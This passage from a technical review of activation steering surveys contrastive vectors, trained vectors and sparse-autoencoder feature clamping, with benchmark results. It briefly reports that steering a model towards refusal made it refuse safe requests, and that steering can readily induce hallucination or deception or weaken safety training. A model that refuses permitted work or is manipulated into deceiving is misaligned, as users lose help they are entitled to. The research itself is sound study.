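and the mean is $(0, 1)$. The large differences have cancelled, and what remains is a pure formality vector. After rescaling it has length 1, like any other steering vector, so nothing about its length gives the problem away. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* gives this as a general weakness of the method, since it considers only the average response, and large responses from single pairs can cancel.

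Directional agreement is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product after both are rescaled to length 1, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The agreement is $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$ in the first case and $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ in the second.

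Partial cancellation is probably more common. If four pairs differ by $(3, 0)$ and a fifth by $(-3, 0)$, the mean is $(1.8, 0)$. Adding this vector moves the residual stream in the right direction for most prompts, but in the wrong direction for prompts that resemble the fifth pair.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence that this happens in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They measured success by steerability, which has since become a common metric. To calculate it, they vary the steering strength, record how much higher the logit of the desired answer is than that of the undesired one, and take the slope of the best-fitting line. A negative slope means the vector produces the reverse of the intended effect. Bas and Novak's summary of the results is that many behaviours did not respond to steering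 at any layer or strength, and some responded in reverse. Spurious biases also accounted for a substantial part of the effect on individual prompts. For example, a vector built from multiple-choice questions could encode a preference for option A if the desired answer were usually option A.

Later work found the same inconsistency within behaviours that respond well to steering on average. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven styles of prompt. All seven had a positive average effect, but the effect varied widely between test questions and was often in the wrong direction. Luo and colleagues' vector against sycophancy raised the score by an average of 4.2 logits over 128 questions, but lowered it by 1.5 logits or more on at least seven of them.

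An average improvement can thus hide a minority of prompts on which steering makes the behaviour worse. This matters most when the vector is meant as a safeguard, because a user may not know which prompts those are.

### Predicting which vectors will work

Low directional agreement is a fairly good warning sign that steering will be unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis, examined 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the training differences agreed more in direction and when the positive and negative examples were more clearly separated along the vector. Braun argues that steering can be unreliable because the method can only add one fixed direction, and many behaviours do not correspond to one.

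Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and to 38 datasets, of which 26 concerned personas, five truthfulness and seven safety. They built each vector from half of a dataset and measured steerability on the other half. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

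$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \bar d \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

which divides the squared length of the mean difference by the total variance within the positive and the negative examples. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 over all models and between 0.69 and 0.82 within each of them. Directional agreement did almost as well, at 0.63 to 0.82. The correlation for the ratio remained at 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai removed differences between datasets, and also after they removed differences between layers. A correlation of 0.76 accounts for a little under 60% of the variation, so the ratio is useful for screening vectors but cannot replace a test of the behaviour.

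To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from overlapping directions they had chosen, so they could compare the estimated vector with the true one. The ratio's correlation was 0.91 with how closely the two vectors aligned, −0.33 with the number of other features active at once, and essentially zero with how much the features overlapped. This suggests that steering often fails because the mean difference misses the intended direction, rather than because the model packs its features too tightly. But the simulation assumes that a single true direction exists, which Braun doubts for many behaviours.

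Bas and Novak reached the opposite conclusion about separation. Across their 50 behaviours, the size of the difference between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with how strongly the steered text showed the trait, which is indistinguishable from zero. The studies may not conflict, because they used different measures. Bas and Novak did not divide the size of the difference by the spread, and the mean difference can be large even when the individual examples vary widely. They also had another language model score the level of a trait in free text, while Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how fast a logit changed with steering strength on multiple-choice questions. Nobody has shown that the signal-to-noise ratio predicts how well steering works in ordinary written replies, and Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test whether the easily steered behaviours came with a loss of fluency.

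### Vectors trained by gradient descent

If averaging misses the right direction, one can search for a better one. The researcher starts with an arbitrary vector, adds it to the stream, computes how probable the model makes a set of desired replies, and adjusts the vector by gradient descent to raise that probability. The model's own weights stay fixed. In the simplest version, the training maximises

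$$\sum_{(x,\,y)} \log p\,(y \mid x;\; h + \alpha v)$$

over prompts $x$ and replies $y$ that show the behaviour. The mean difference records how activations differ between two sets of texts, whether or not later layers make any use of that difference. Training instead selects a vector for its effect on the output.

Researchers sought better vectors partly because prompting beat every steering method that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested in their benchmark *AxBench*. In response, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, a training objective that teaches one vector both to promote a concept and to suppress it. The vector is trained to make the model prefer replies that contain the concept when it is applied with a positive strength, and replies that lack the concept when it is projected out of the residual stream.

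Training takes more computation and involves more settings to tune, and according to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), the vectors are also harder to interpret. That paper argues for checking whether a simple vector is good enough before trying anything more elaborate. It also describes ways to repair the average that take less computation than training, such as discarding inconsistent pairs or limiting the influence of pairs with unusually large differences. In the example with five pairs, discarding inconsistent pairs would remove the one that points the wrong way. But after rescaling to length 1, the vector would be the same as before, and it would still push the stream the wrong way on prompts like the fifth. Dropping a pair helps only if that pair had turned the mean away from the intended direction.

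Citing RePS and a companion comparison from 2026, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, Hewitt concludes that trained vectors steer better than mean differences while preserving the quality of the text and causing fewer unintended effects. The companion's title separates the form of an intervention, here the addition of one fixed vector, from the estimator, the procedure that picks the vector. When contrastive steering fails, the cause may be the estimator, in which case another vector of the same form could succeed.

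Defenders of mean differences can reply that they are more natural than optimised vectors, because they come from activations the model really produced, while an optimiser may find a direction the model never uses. Hewitt sees no reason to accept this, because averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are odd too, and asks anyone who relies on naturalness to define it. The objection matters little for controlling a model, where only the results count. It matters more for learning how the model represents a concept, but a mean difference doesn't settle that question either, as the formality vector above shows.

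### The same method on other models

Researchers have often demonstrated steering on only a few models. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) complained that the field lacked consistent evaluation across tasks and datasets. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest check so far, tested three related methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

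Two of the methods compress worked examples into a vector. From a prompt with several pairs such as "France: Paris", a model can infer the task and name the capital of another country. A task vector is the residual stream at one layer after such a prompt, and the researcher uses it to replace the stream in a run without examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few influential attention heads, and the researcher adds it to the stream. If either vector captures the task, the model should perform it without examples. Da Silva and colleagues tried 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation, and compared the model's accuracy using each vector with its accuracy when given five examples. The table shows the percentage of model-task combinations that reached each share of the five-example accuracy.

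| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures favor the methods, since even the default function vectors were applied at the best layer. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. The assumption that a few heads carry the task also failed in some cases. For naming capitals in Mistral 7B v0.3, the function vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation out of English was difficult for many models. Task vectors were more reliable on larger models and worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

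The third method, DoLa, compares the probabilities that the model's final layer gives to each word with those read from an earlier layer, and favours words whose probability has risen. It does not add a vector. The method assumes that factual knowledge enters gradually, so a late rise in a word's probability is taken as a sign that the word is correct. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32%. Of the nine other models, only Pythia 6.9B improved (from 23% to 26%), and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. Da Silva and colleagues followed the probabilities layer by layer in several models and found that correct and incorrect answers rose at the same layer, which leaves little difference for DoLa to use.

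None of the three methods subtracts examples without a behaviour from examples with it, so the results don't directly measure contrastive vectors. They do show that generalising from one model is risky. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture and found no clear pattern. They suspect the training data plays a role but could not test this.

### Traits, styles and learned facts

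Some kinds of behaviour are much easier to steer than others. Bas and Novak compared steering with an ordinary instruction ("You are ...") for 50 behaviours in five categories. They estimated each vector from five prompts that encouraged the behaviour and five that encouraged its opposite or neutral behaviour, combining each prompt with 20 questions. They then added the vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4.1 rated how well each reply showed the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100.

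Steering did slightly better than prompting the same model on personality traits such as extraversion (90.8 against 87.9) and on undesirable tendencies such as deception and manipulation (71.3 against 69.4). It did worse on recognisable types of person such as pirates and athletes (67.1 against 88.7), and far worse on public figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing (51.4 against 89.1). Results for style were mixed, as steering could produce double spacing but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters. The largest gain was for hallucination, where steering beat the prompt by more than 60 points. This is worrying because it means that anyone with access to the activations can easily make the model hallucinate.

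Bas and Novak interpret the pattern as a divide between dispositions, which a vector can strengthen or weaken, and knowledge, which it cannot supply. This needs some qualification, because the model has evidently learned a good deal about Marie Curie and uses it when prompted. A more likely obstacle is that steering adds the same vector at every position. A constant push towards cheerfulness suits almost any sentence, but speaking as Curie requires different facts for different questions. When the prompt names her, attention can retrieve the facts relevant to each question.

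The trait scores also overstate how usable the text was. Over all trials, steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence. Prompted replies from Bas and Novak's two baseline models averaged 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance, and about 88 for coherence. A reply can score high for extraversion and still ignore the question. Steering towards a personality trait can therefore achieve the intended effect but lack the fluency that clean control requires.

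### New tasks and several traits at once

A vector estimated from one kind of text may have a weaker effect on another. Braun lists prompt changes among the conditions under which vectors generalise poorly, and a vector for a writing style can also generalise poorly if it is built from one kind of document and applied to a different kind. The vector contains whatever distinguished the original examples, and some of that may be irrelevant or unhelpful for the new text.

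Steering can have a weaker effect even on new examples of the same task. Luo and colleagues repeated their study of sycophancy with claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, using 512 items to construct the steering vectors and 1,024 to test them. Steering still moved the logits towards the right answer in Qwen3-14B, by 0.37 on average. It had no reliable effect on them in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and in Gemma 3 27B it moved them slightly towards the wrong answer. Accuracy did not reliably improve in any of the three models. A shift in the logits changes the answer only if the two options were already close, so reporting logits alone can make steering look more useful than it is.

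When traits are combined, overlap between their directions changes how strongly each one is applied. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the directions for formality and politeness had a dot product of 0.8. Adding each with a strength of 3 raises the reading for formality by $3 + 3 \times 0.8 = 5.4$, almost twice the intended amount, and raises the reading for politeness equally. If the dot product were −0.8, each reading would rise by only 0.6. Solving for the right strengths can correct for such overlaps, but each added trait also makes the combined vector longer unless the directions oppose each other, and a longer vector brings the text closer to the point where fluency collapses.

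*Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) introduces K-Steering, which trains a classifier to recognise several attributes from an activation, then moves the activation in whatever direction raises the classifier's scores for the desired ones. Unlike a fixed steering vector, this direction can depend on the current text. On collections of conversational tones and debating styles, K-Steering matched or beat the established baselines. The classifier makes it easier to coordinate the traits, but an activation can still be pushed too far. Many small steps gave smooth improvements, while repeated large steps degraded the text.

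### Is the effect specific to the concept?

Steering a model towards a harmless trait can weaken its safety training, and testing for the trait itself would not reveal this. The vector's effect on the behaviour it targets can also be unclear. A vector meant to reduce sycophancy might make the model more attentive to facts, or it might make the model contradict the user regardless of the facts. The usual control is to compare the vector with random directions. *SteerCheck* audits what that comparison can establish.

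At layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, a contrastive vector for reducing sycophancy raised the score by 4.23 logits. Luo and colleagues compared it with 960 other vectors that caused the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. A third of these pointed in random directions, and another third were random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most. The rest were built from the same pairs as the original vector, but with the positive text in each pair chosen at random.

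| Comparison vectors (320 of each) | Effect exceeded by only 5% of them | Number that beat the real vector | Share with a cosine to the real vector of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Mixtures of the eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Same pairs, random labels | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

The real vector clearly beat the random directions and the mixtures, but not the vectors with random labels, at the strict significance level that Luo and colleagues had fixed in advance. Random directions raised the score by 1.12 logits on average, about a quarter of the real effect, so a comparison with only the unsteered model would overstate the concept's effect.

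The failure against random labels is less damaging than it sounds, because those vectors often resemble the real one. The first two-dimensional case shows why. Its differences were $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. Swapping the labels of both pairs gives the exact opposite of the original vector, and swapping neither gives the original back. Only swapping one of the two produces something different. In general, the standard deviation of the cosine between a relabelled vector and the original is approximately

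$$A = \frac{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i (d_i \cdot v)^2}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2}}$$

For the audited vector, $A$ was 0.61 and the measured value was 0.58. Adding more pairs does not shrink it. So the agreement between pairs that makes a vector reliable also makes this control harder to outperform.

Of the 960 vectors, those with a cosine of about 0.3 with the real one had 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85%. Vectors pointing nearly the opposite way lowered the score, and the exact negative of the real vector lowered it by 3.90 logits. The direction clearly matters, since the effect of a general disturbance would not reverse when the vector's sign did. But many quite different directions produce most of the same effect, which fits Braun and colleagues' finding that their seven prompt styles gave vectors with different directions and similar performance. A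 cosine of 0.3 is still far from random in a space this large, where random directions had cosines of around 0.01. The audit therefore supports the claim that the vector contains something relevant to the behaviour, but not the claim that it is the model's direction for honesty.

Luo and colleagues tested the rival explanation, that steering makes the model contradict the user reflexively, with 64 science facts. For each fact they wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They applied the vectors for Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored the answers in two ways, which gave four results. Steering raised the score in all four when the user was wrong, but in three it also lowered the score when the user was right, as one would expect from a vector that encourages disagreement.

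When three people rated the models' written replies, the results differed from the logit scores. With steering, DeepSeek corrected mistaken users 17 percentage points more often and did no worse with users who were right. Qwen, the only model to pass any of the logit-based tests, improved by less than 2 points with mistaken users.

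## Steering with features learned by sparse autoencoders

A contrastive vector requires a new set of paired texts for every behaviour. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a dictionary of features at once, each with a decoder vector to steer along, without anyone choosing the concepts in advance. But the features are unlabelled, so someone has to work out what each one represents.

### From a numbered feature to a label

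Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it. A feature is inactive on almost all tokens, so Templeton and colleagues study the passages where it fires. Feature 31,164,353 in their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet fires most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although they trained the SAE only on text.

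People can't label millions of features by hand, so a second language model writes most of the short labels, based on passages that activate each feature. Researchers can then give a model only the label, ask it to predict how strongly the feature will activate on other passages, and score the label by how well the predictions correlate with the real values. For a few features, Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus rate how well roughly 1,000 activating passages fitted the label. The passages that activated a feature strongly all fitted its label closely.

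Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that such a label is based entirely on what activates the feature, not on what the feature does to the model's behaviour.

### Clamping in practice

To steer, a researcher picks a feature by its label and clamps it. The SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of an activation $x$ is imperfect, so Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, record the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ and add it back after the edit. If clamping changes the feature's value from $z_f$ to $\alpha$, and $d_f$ is its decoder vector, the result is

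$$\hat{x} + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f + e = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

Without the error term, later layers would receive a degraded activation even if the researcher changed no feature at all.

If a coffee feature has a value of 3 at "espresso" and 0 at "Tuesday", clamping it to 20 adds 17 times its decoder vector at "espresso" and 20 times at "Tuesday". The intervention is therefore strongest where the concept is absent.

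Published steering strengths are hard to compare because the same number may represent a much stronger or weaker intervention in one paper than in another. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp features to absolute values between 100 and 575, while other researchers use multiples of a feature's highest recorded value or add a multiple of its decoder vector.

### Golden Gate Claude and the steering sweet spot

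In May 2024 Anthropic put a version of Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if a user asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and if asked for a love story, it would write one about a car longing to cross the bridge in fog. Willison (2024, *Golden Gate Claude*) asked it for pet pelican names, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

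Anthropic called the edit "a precise, surgical change". That fairly describes where the edit acted, since it altered one feature, but the model also mentioned the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant. Clamping a feature at tokens where it is normally inactive would be expected to have this effect. The demonstration did show that the feature could influence a commercial model's output, which the feature's label alone could not show.

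Five months later, a team led by Esin Durmus measured such effects systematically in Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). They steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

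Within that range, some features had the effects their labels suggested. Moving the feature for an anti-abortion stance from −5 to 5 raised the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, lowered bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering. But a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature also raised the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration.

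These side effects appeared at strengths that barely affected MMLU, so a test of general ability would have missed them. One limitation of the experiment is that the team steered the user's question as well as the reply, which may have changed how the model understood the question. In limited trials on the two political topics, Anthropic reported that prompting had comparable side effects.

Steering can also reduce a model's general ability. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini towards refusal made it refuse more safe requests and lowered its scores on benchmarks of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a benchmark question, so excessive refusal doesn't explain the lower scores.

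### A replication on Llama 3.1

Ronge and colleagues reproduced Anthropic's basic results with public tools: Llama 3.1 8B and one SAE for each of its 32 layers, with about 32,000 features per layer. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly the more closely a sentence concerned coffee. Steering with this feature at a strength of 2 changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. At −2, the model no longer continued a sentence about a Brazilian crop eaten at Swedish breakfasts with "Arabica coffee". More abstract features, such as one for regret and sadness, also worked as labelled.

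Features in the middle layers gave the best compromise between influence and control. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and steering in late layers had little effect. Three features in layers 6, 19 and 29 shared the label "references to coffee" but fired on different words and steered the model differently. The one in layer 29 responded to the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

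Whether a feature fired depended on context in ways its label didn't reveal. A feature for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fired on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone. Another, labeled as being about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens. Layer 18 alone had five coffee features, and Ronge and colleagues could not tell them apart by testing each on words chosen to match its label.

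Increasing the strength sometimes changed the topic instead of intensifying it. With a tennis feature, the sport the model named as its favourite changed from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1 and to tennis at 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced text about coffee at 5, but about tea at 6 and 8, where the grammar also started to fail. Other features still worked at 15. The common safe range that Anthropic found for 29 features therefore doesn't seem to apply here, although the units may differ.

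Ronge and colleagues object that the sweet spot shows only where steering leaves ability intact, and that a feature with no effect would pass this test. They are right about the MMLU results, but Anthropic also measured changes in bias within the same range. The replication has weaknesses too. It used much smaller dictionaries than Anthropic's, and its examples come from single sampled continuations with a fixed random seed, so the switch from baseball to soccer could be chance. It shows that failures are easy to find, but not how common they are.

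### AxBench puts SAEs near the bottom

The dispute over whether SAE steering is useful began in January 2025 with *AxBench*, in which Wu and colleagues compared SAE steering with prompting, fine-tuning and simpler steering methods. They sampled 500 labels of existing SAE features for each of four layers in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and used each label as the concept to steer towards. The SAE method added the decoder vector of the feature with that label. The trained methods learned from 144 examples per concept, half of which GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept.

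Each method then had to work the concept into replies to ten unrelated instructions. A language model rated every reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$), and the overall score was the harmonic mean

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which counts as zero if any rating is zero. A fluent reply that ignores the instruction therefore earns nothing. Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five.

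| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (a trained edit to activations) | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through small added matrices) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |
| SAE feature reselected with labelled data | 0.157 |

A mislabelled feature puts only the SAE at a disadvantage, because the other methods learn the concept from examples. For the last row, Wu and colleagues therefore also used the labelled examples to find the feature that best detected each concept. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the steering score fell slightly, which suggests that a feature can detect a concept well and still be poor at steering the model to produce it.

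Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels were part of the problem, since automatic labelling tends to favour specific words over abstract ideas. Their benchmark therefore tests the SAE together with its labels.

### Features that detect and features that drive

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied that researchers had been choosing the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. To tell the two apart, they multiply a feature's decoder vector by the unembedding matrix and list the 20 tokens whose scores it raises most.

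The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest among possible next words. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

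and subtract the value of $P$ without steering. This takes about one run of the model per feature and no labelled data.

Two features in Gemma 2 2B show how input and output scores can differ. One, in layer 8, fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Steering with it had little effect until the strength was high, when the model repeated "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". The other, in layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair, but too much strength produced "hair hair hair".

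In a sample of 100 random features per layer, features in the first half of the network typically had high input scores, and those in the last third typically had high output scores. Features in between tended to score low on both. The few features that scored high on both often steered badly. For example, steering with a feature for "contact" made the model repeat "lenses".

Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1 when steering Gemma 2 9B on AxBench's concepts. The SAE score rose from 0.191 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.140 to 0.470 at layer 31, compared with the results Wu and colleagues had reported. The new scores were close to LoRA's at layer 20 and better than ReFT-r1's at layer 31, but only about half of prompting's.

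Selection explains only part of that gain. When Arad and colleagues repeated the test without any filter, they already scored 0.293 and 0.387, so about three quarters of the improvement at layer 31 came before selection. They suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge could be responsible. Either might have raised the baseline scores too, but Arad and colleagues took those from the original paper. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose features were removed by the filter, while the baselines cover every concept. In their random sample, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features.

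### Labels from Stack Exchange

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued that the labels were the problem. They matched features to the tags that users had given their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum, instead of asking a language model to describe the features. A feature matches a tag well if it fires on a large enough share of the words in most posts with that tag, but in few other posts. They discarded rare tags and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches for each forum.

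On several forums, these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, far above the original scores for SAEs and the difference of means. The paper's subtitle therefore states that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". Prompting still scored higher. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

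The three studies differ in what they ask of an SAE:

| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Language model | Language model | Users' tags |
| Features tested | Random sample of labelled features | Those with an output score of at least 0.1 | The 50 best matches per forum |
| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
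| SAE result | 0.191 and 0.140 | 0.546 and 0.470 | Near LoRA's 0.6 on several forums |
| Prompting | 1.075 and 1.072 | Not repeated | Repeated, and still better |

Wu and colleagues state that they selected the steering strength separately for every concept in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore seem to be mistaken in emphasising that AxBench used a single strength for all features while they chose one for each.

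The easier labels probably matter more. Prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with the original labels, which suggests that a tag like "baseball" is easier to work into a reply than a typical automatic description. LoRA and the difference of means might have benefited too, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun them on the new concepts. Their claim to beat simple baselines therefore relies on scores from different tasks. Their evidence that the labels themselves improved is stronger, because the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed on ratings of the concept alone.

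The two replies also differ on why SAE steering improves. Performance fell only modestly when Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the output score from their selection, but Arad and colleagues treat that score as the key to finding useful features. Perhaps features that match a user's tag across a whole post tend to influence the output anyway. AxBench seems to have underestimated the best SAE features, but both replies start from features known to be promising. A user usually starts from a concept, and the dictionary may not contain a good feature for it.

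### Predicting side effects before steering

AxBench's ratings would not show that a feature for gender bias also changes answers about age. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, June 2026) examines whether one can identify features with such side effects before steering with them. For each of four models (GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B), Duan took 300 features from an SAE. Duan added each feature's decoder vector once, at the last token of many short passages, and recorded two kinds of effect.

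Stability measures whether steering changes the next-word scores in a consistent direction. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in all the logits on passage $i$, and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change over $n$ passages, then

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos\left(\Delta\ell_i,\, \overline{\Delta\ell}\right)\right|$$

Collateral spread measures the side effects of steering a feature. Duan counted how many features in a later layer changed by more than 0.05, averaged the count over passages, and divided it by the average size of the change in the logits. Dividing keeps a feature from seeming to have few side effects merely because it has little effect overall.

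Because the formula for $S$ takes the absolute value of each cosine, $S$ can reach its maximum of 1 even when steering has opposite effects on different passages. Suppose steering changes the logits by $(1, 0)$ on two passages and by $(-1, 0)$ on a third. The average change is $(1/3, 0)$ and the three cosines are 1, 1 and −1, so $S$ is 1. Duan also computed a signed version, which gives 1/3 here, but used the absolute version for the main test of whether one can select clean features.

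The predictions used statistics that can be computed without steering, including how closely a feature's decoder vector aligns with its nearest neighbours in the dictionary (crowding), how often the feature fires together with others, and how strongly its decoder vector directly affects the logits. Crowding should matter because a decoder vector that overlaps with the directions to which many later features are sensitive will disturb all of those features.

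A linear model fitted to these statistics ranked unseen features moderately well in every setting. The rank correlation between predicted and measured values ranged from 0.40 to 0.59 for signed stability, and from 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of later features disturbed. Predictions based only on how often a feature fires did considerably worse.

Duan then selected features that the fitted model predicted would be clean or messy and steered with them on new passages. The table shows the main comparison for each model, with the predicted clean group first. An asterisk marks a difference that was statistically significant before correction for multiple tests.

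| Model | Stability (higher is cleaner) | Collateral spread (lower is cleaner) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 vs 0.538* | 3.49 vs 4.01* |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 vs 0.803* | 0.682 vs 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 vs 0.214 | 0.433 vs 0.450* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 vs 0.212 | 0.209 vs 0.281* |

Selection improved both measures only in GPT-2 small. In Llama, it reduced collateral spread by about a quarter but did not reliably improve stability, and in Gemma, it reduced spread by less than 4%. Even the supposedly clean features in these two larger models had a stability of about 0.2, so the direction of their effect varied greatly from passage to passage.

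The best single predictor of collateral spread also differed between models: it was crowding in GPT-2 small and the direct effect on the logits in Pythia and Llama. In Gemma, the strongest relationship was between stability and the length of the encoder vector. Duan found that the dictionaries differ in ways that fit this pattern. Decoder vectors are most crowded in the dictionaries for GPT-2 small and Pythia, and much less crowded in Gemma's, where far more features fire together. In Llama's, the direct effect on the logits varies most from feature to feature, and a statistic that varies widely among features is more useful for ranking them.

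Four cases are too few to confirm this explanation. The models also used different types of SAE, so either the model or the dictionary could be responsible. Another experiment suggests that the dictionary matters. Duan replaced Llama's dictionary of about 32,000 features with one of about 128,000, without changing the model. Prediction still worked, but selection improved stability instead of collateral spread.

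Each fitted model was trained on features that Duan had already steered with and measured, so a researcher with a new dictionary would have to steer with a few hundred of its features before predicting the side effects of the rest. The predictions would also cover only what Duan measured, which was next-word scores and features in a later SAE after a single small push. Nobody has tested whether the predictions would identify the features that change a model's answers about age or immigration.

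## How facts and concepts are spread across attention heads and MLP layers

A change to the residual stream takes effect through the components that read it afterwards, so its side effects depend on how the model divides work between attention heads and MLP blocks. Researchers have studied this division most closely in factual recall. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", even a fairly small language model will usually continue with "Seattle". The location of this fact in the model could mean the weights that store it, the components that carry it from "Needle" to the end of the prompt, or the components that raise the score of "Seattle". These can be different parts, and finding each takes a different experiment.

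### Storage, transport and use

A model must store the link between the Space Needle and Seattle in its weights, because activations exist only while the model runs. Attention moves information between positions, and researchers can test for this transfer by preventing one position from attending to another. To study how the model uses the information, they can calculate how much each component adds directly to the logit of "Seattle".

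A single component can do more than one of these jobs. A head that attends from the end of the prompt to "Needle" multiplies the vector at that position by its matrices $W_V W_O$. If those matrices turn a representation of the Space Needle into one of Seattle, the head has both moved information and supplied part of the fact from its weights.

A model can store a fact but fail to retrieve it. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. With longer reasoning, the models recovered up to 65% of the facts they could not recall directly. The researchers inferred storage from the models' answers, so the results don't show which components are responsible for the retrieval failures.

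### From the subject to the answer

The standard account of recall comes from experiments on small models between 2021 and 2023. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) proposed interpreting MLP neurons as memory lookups. They sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model and showed annotators the 25 text openings that activated each neuron most. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word, and in upper layers they more often concerned a topic, such as television series. This evidence is correlational because the researchers did not test the effect of changing a neuron.

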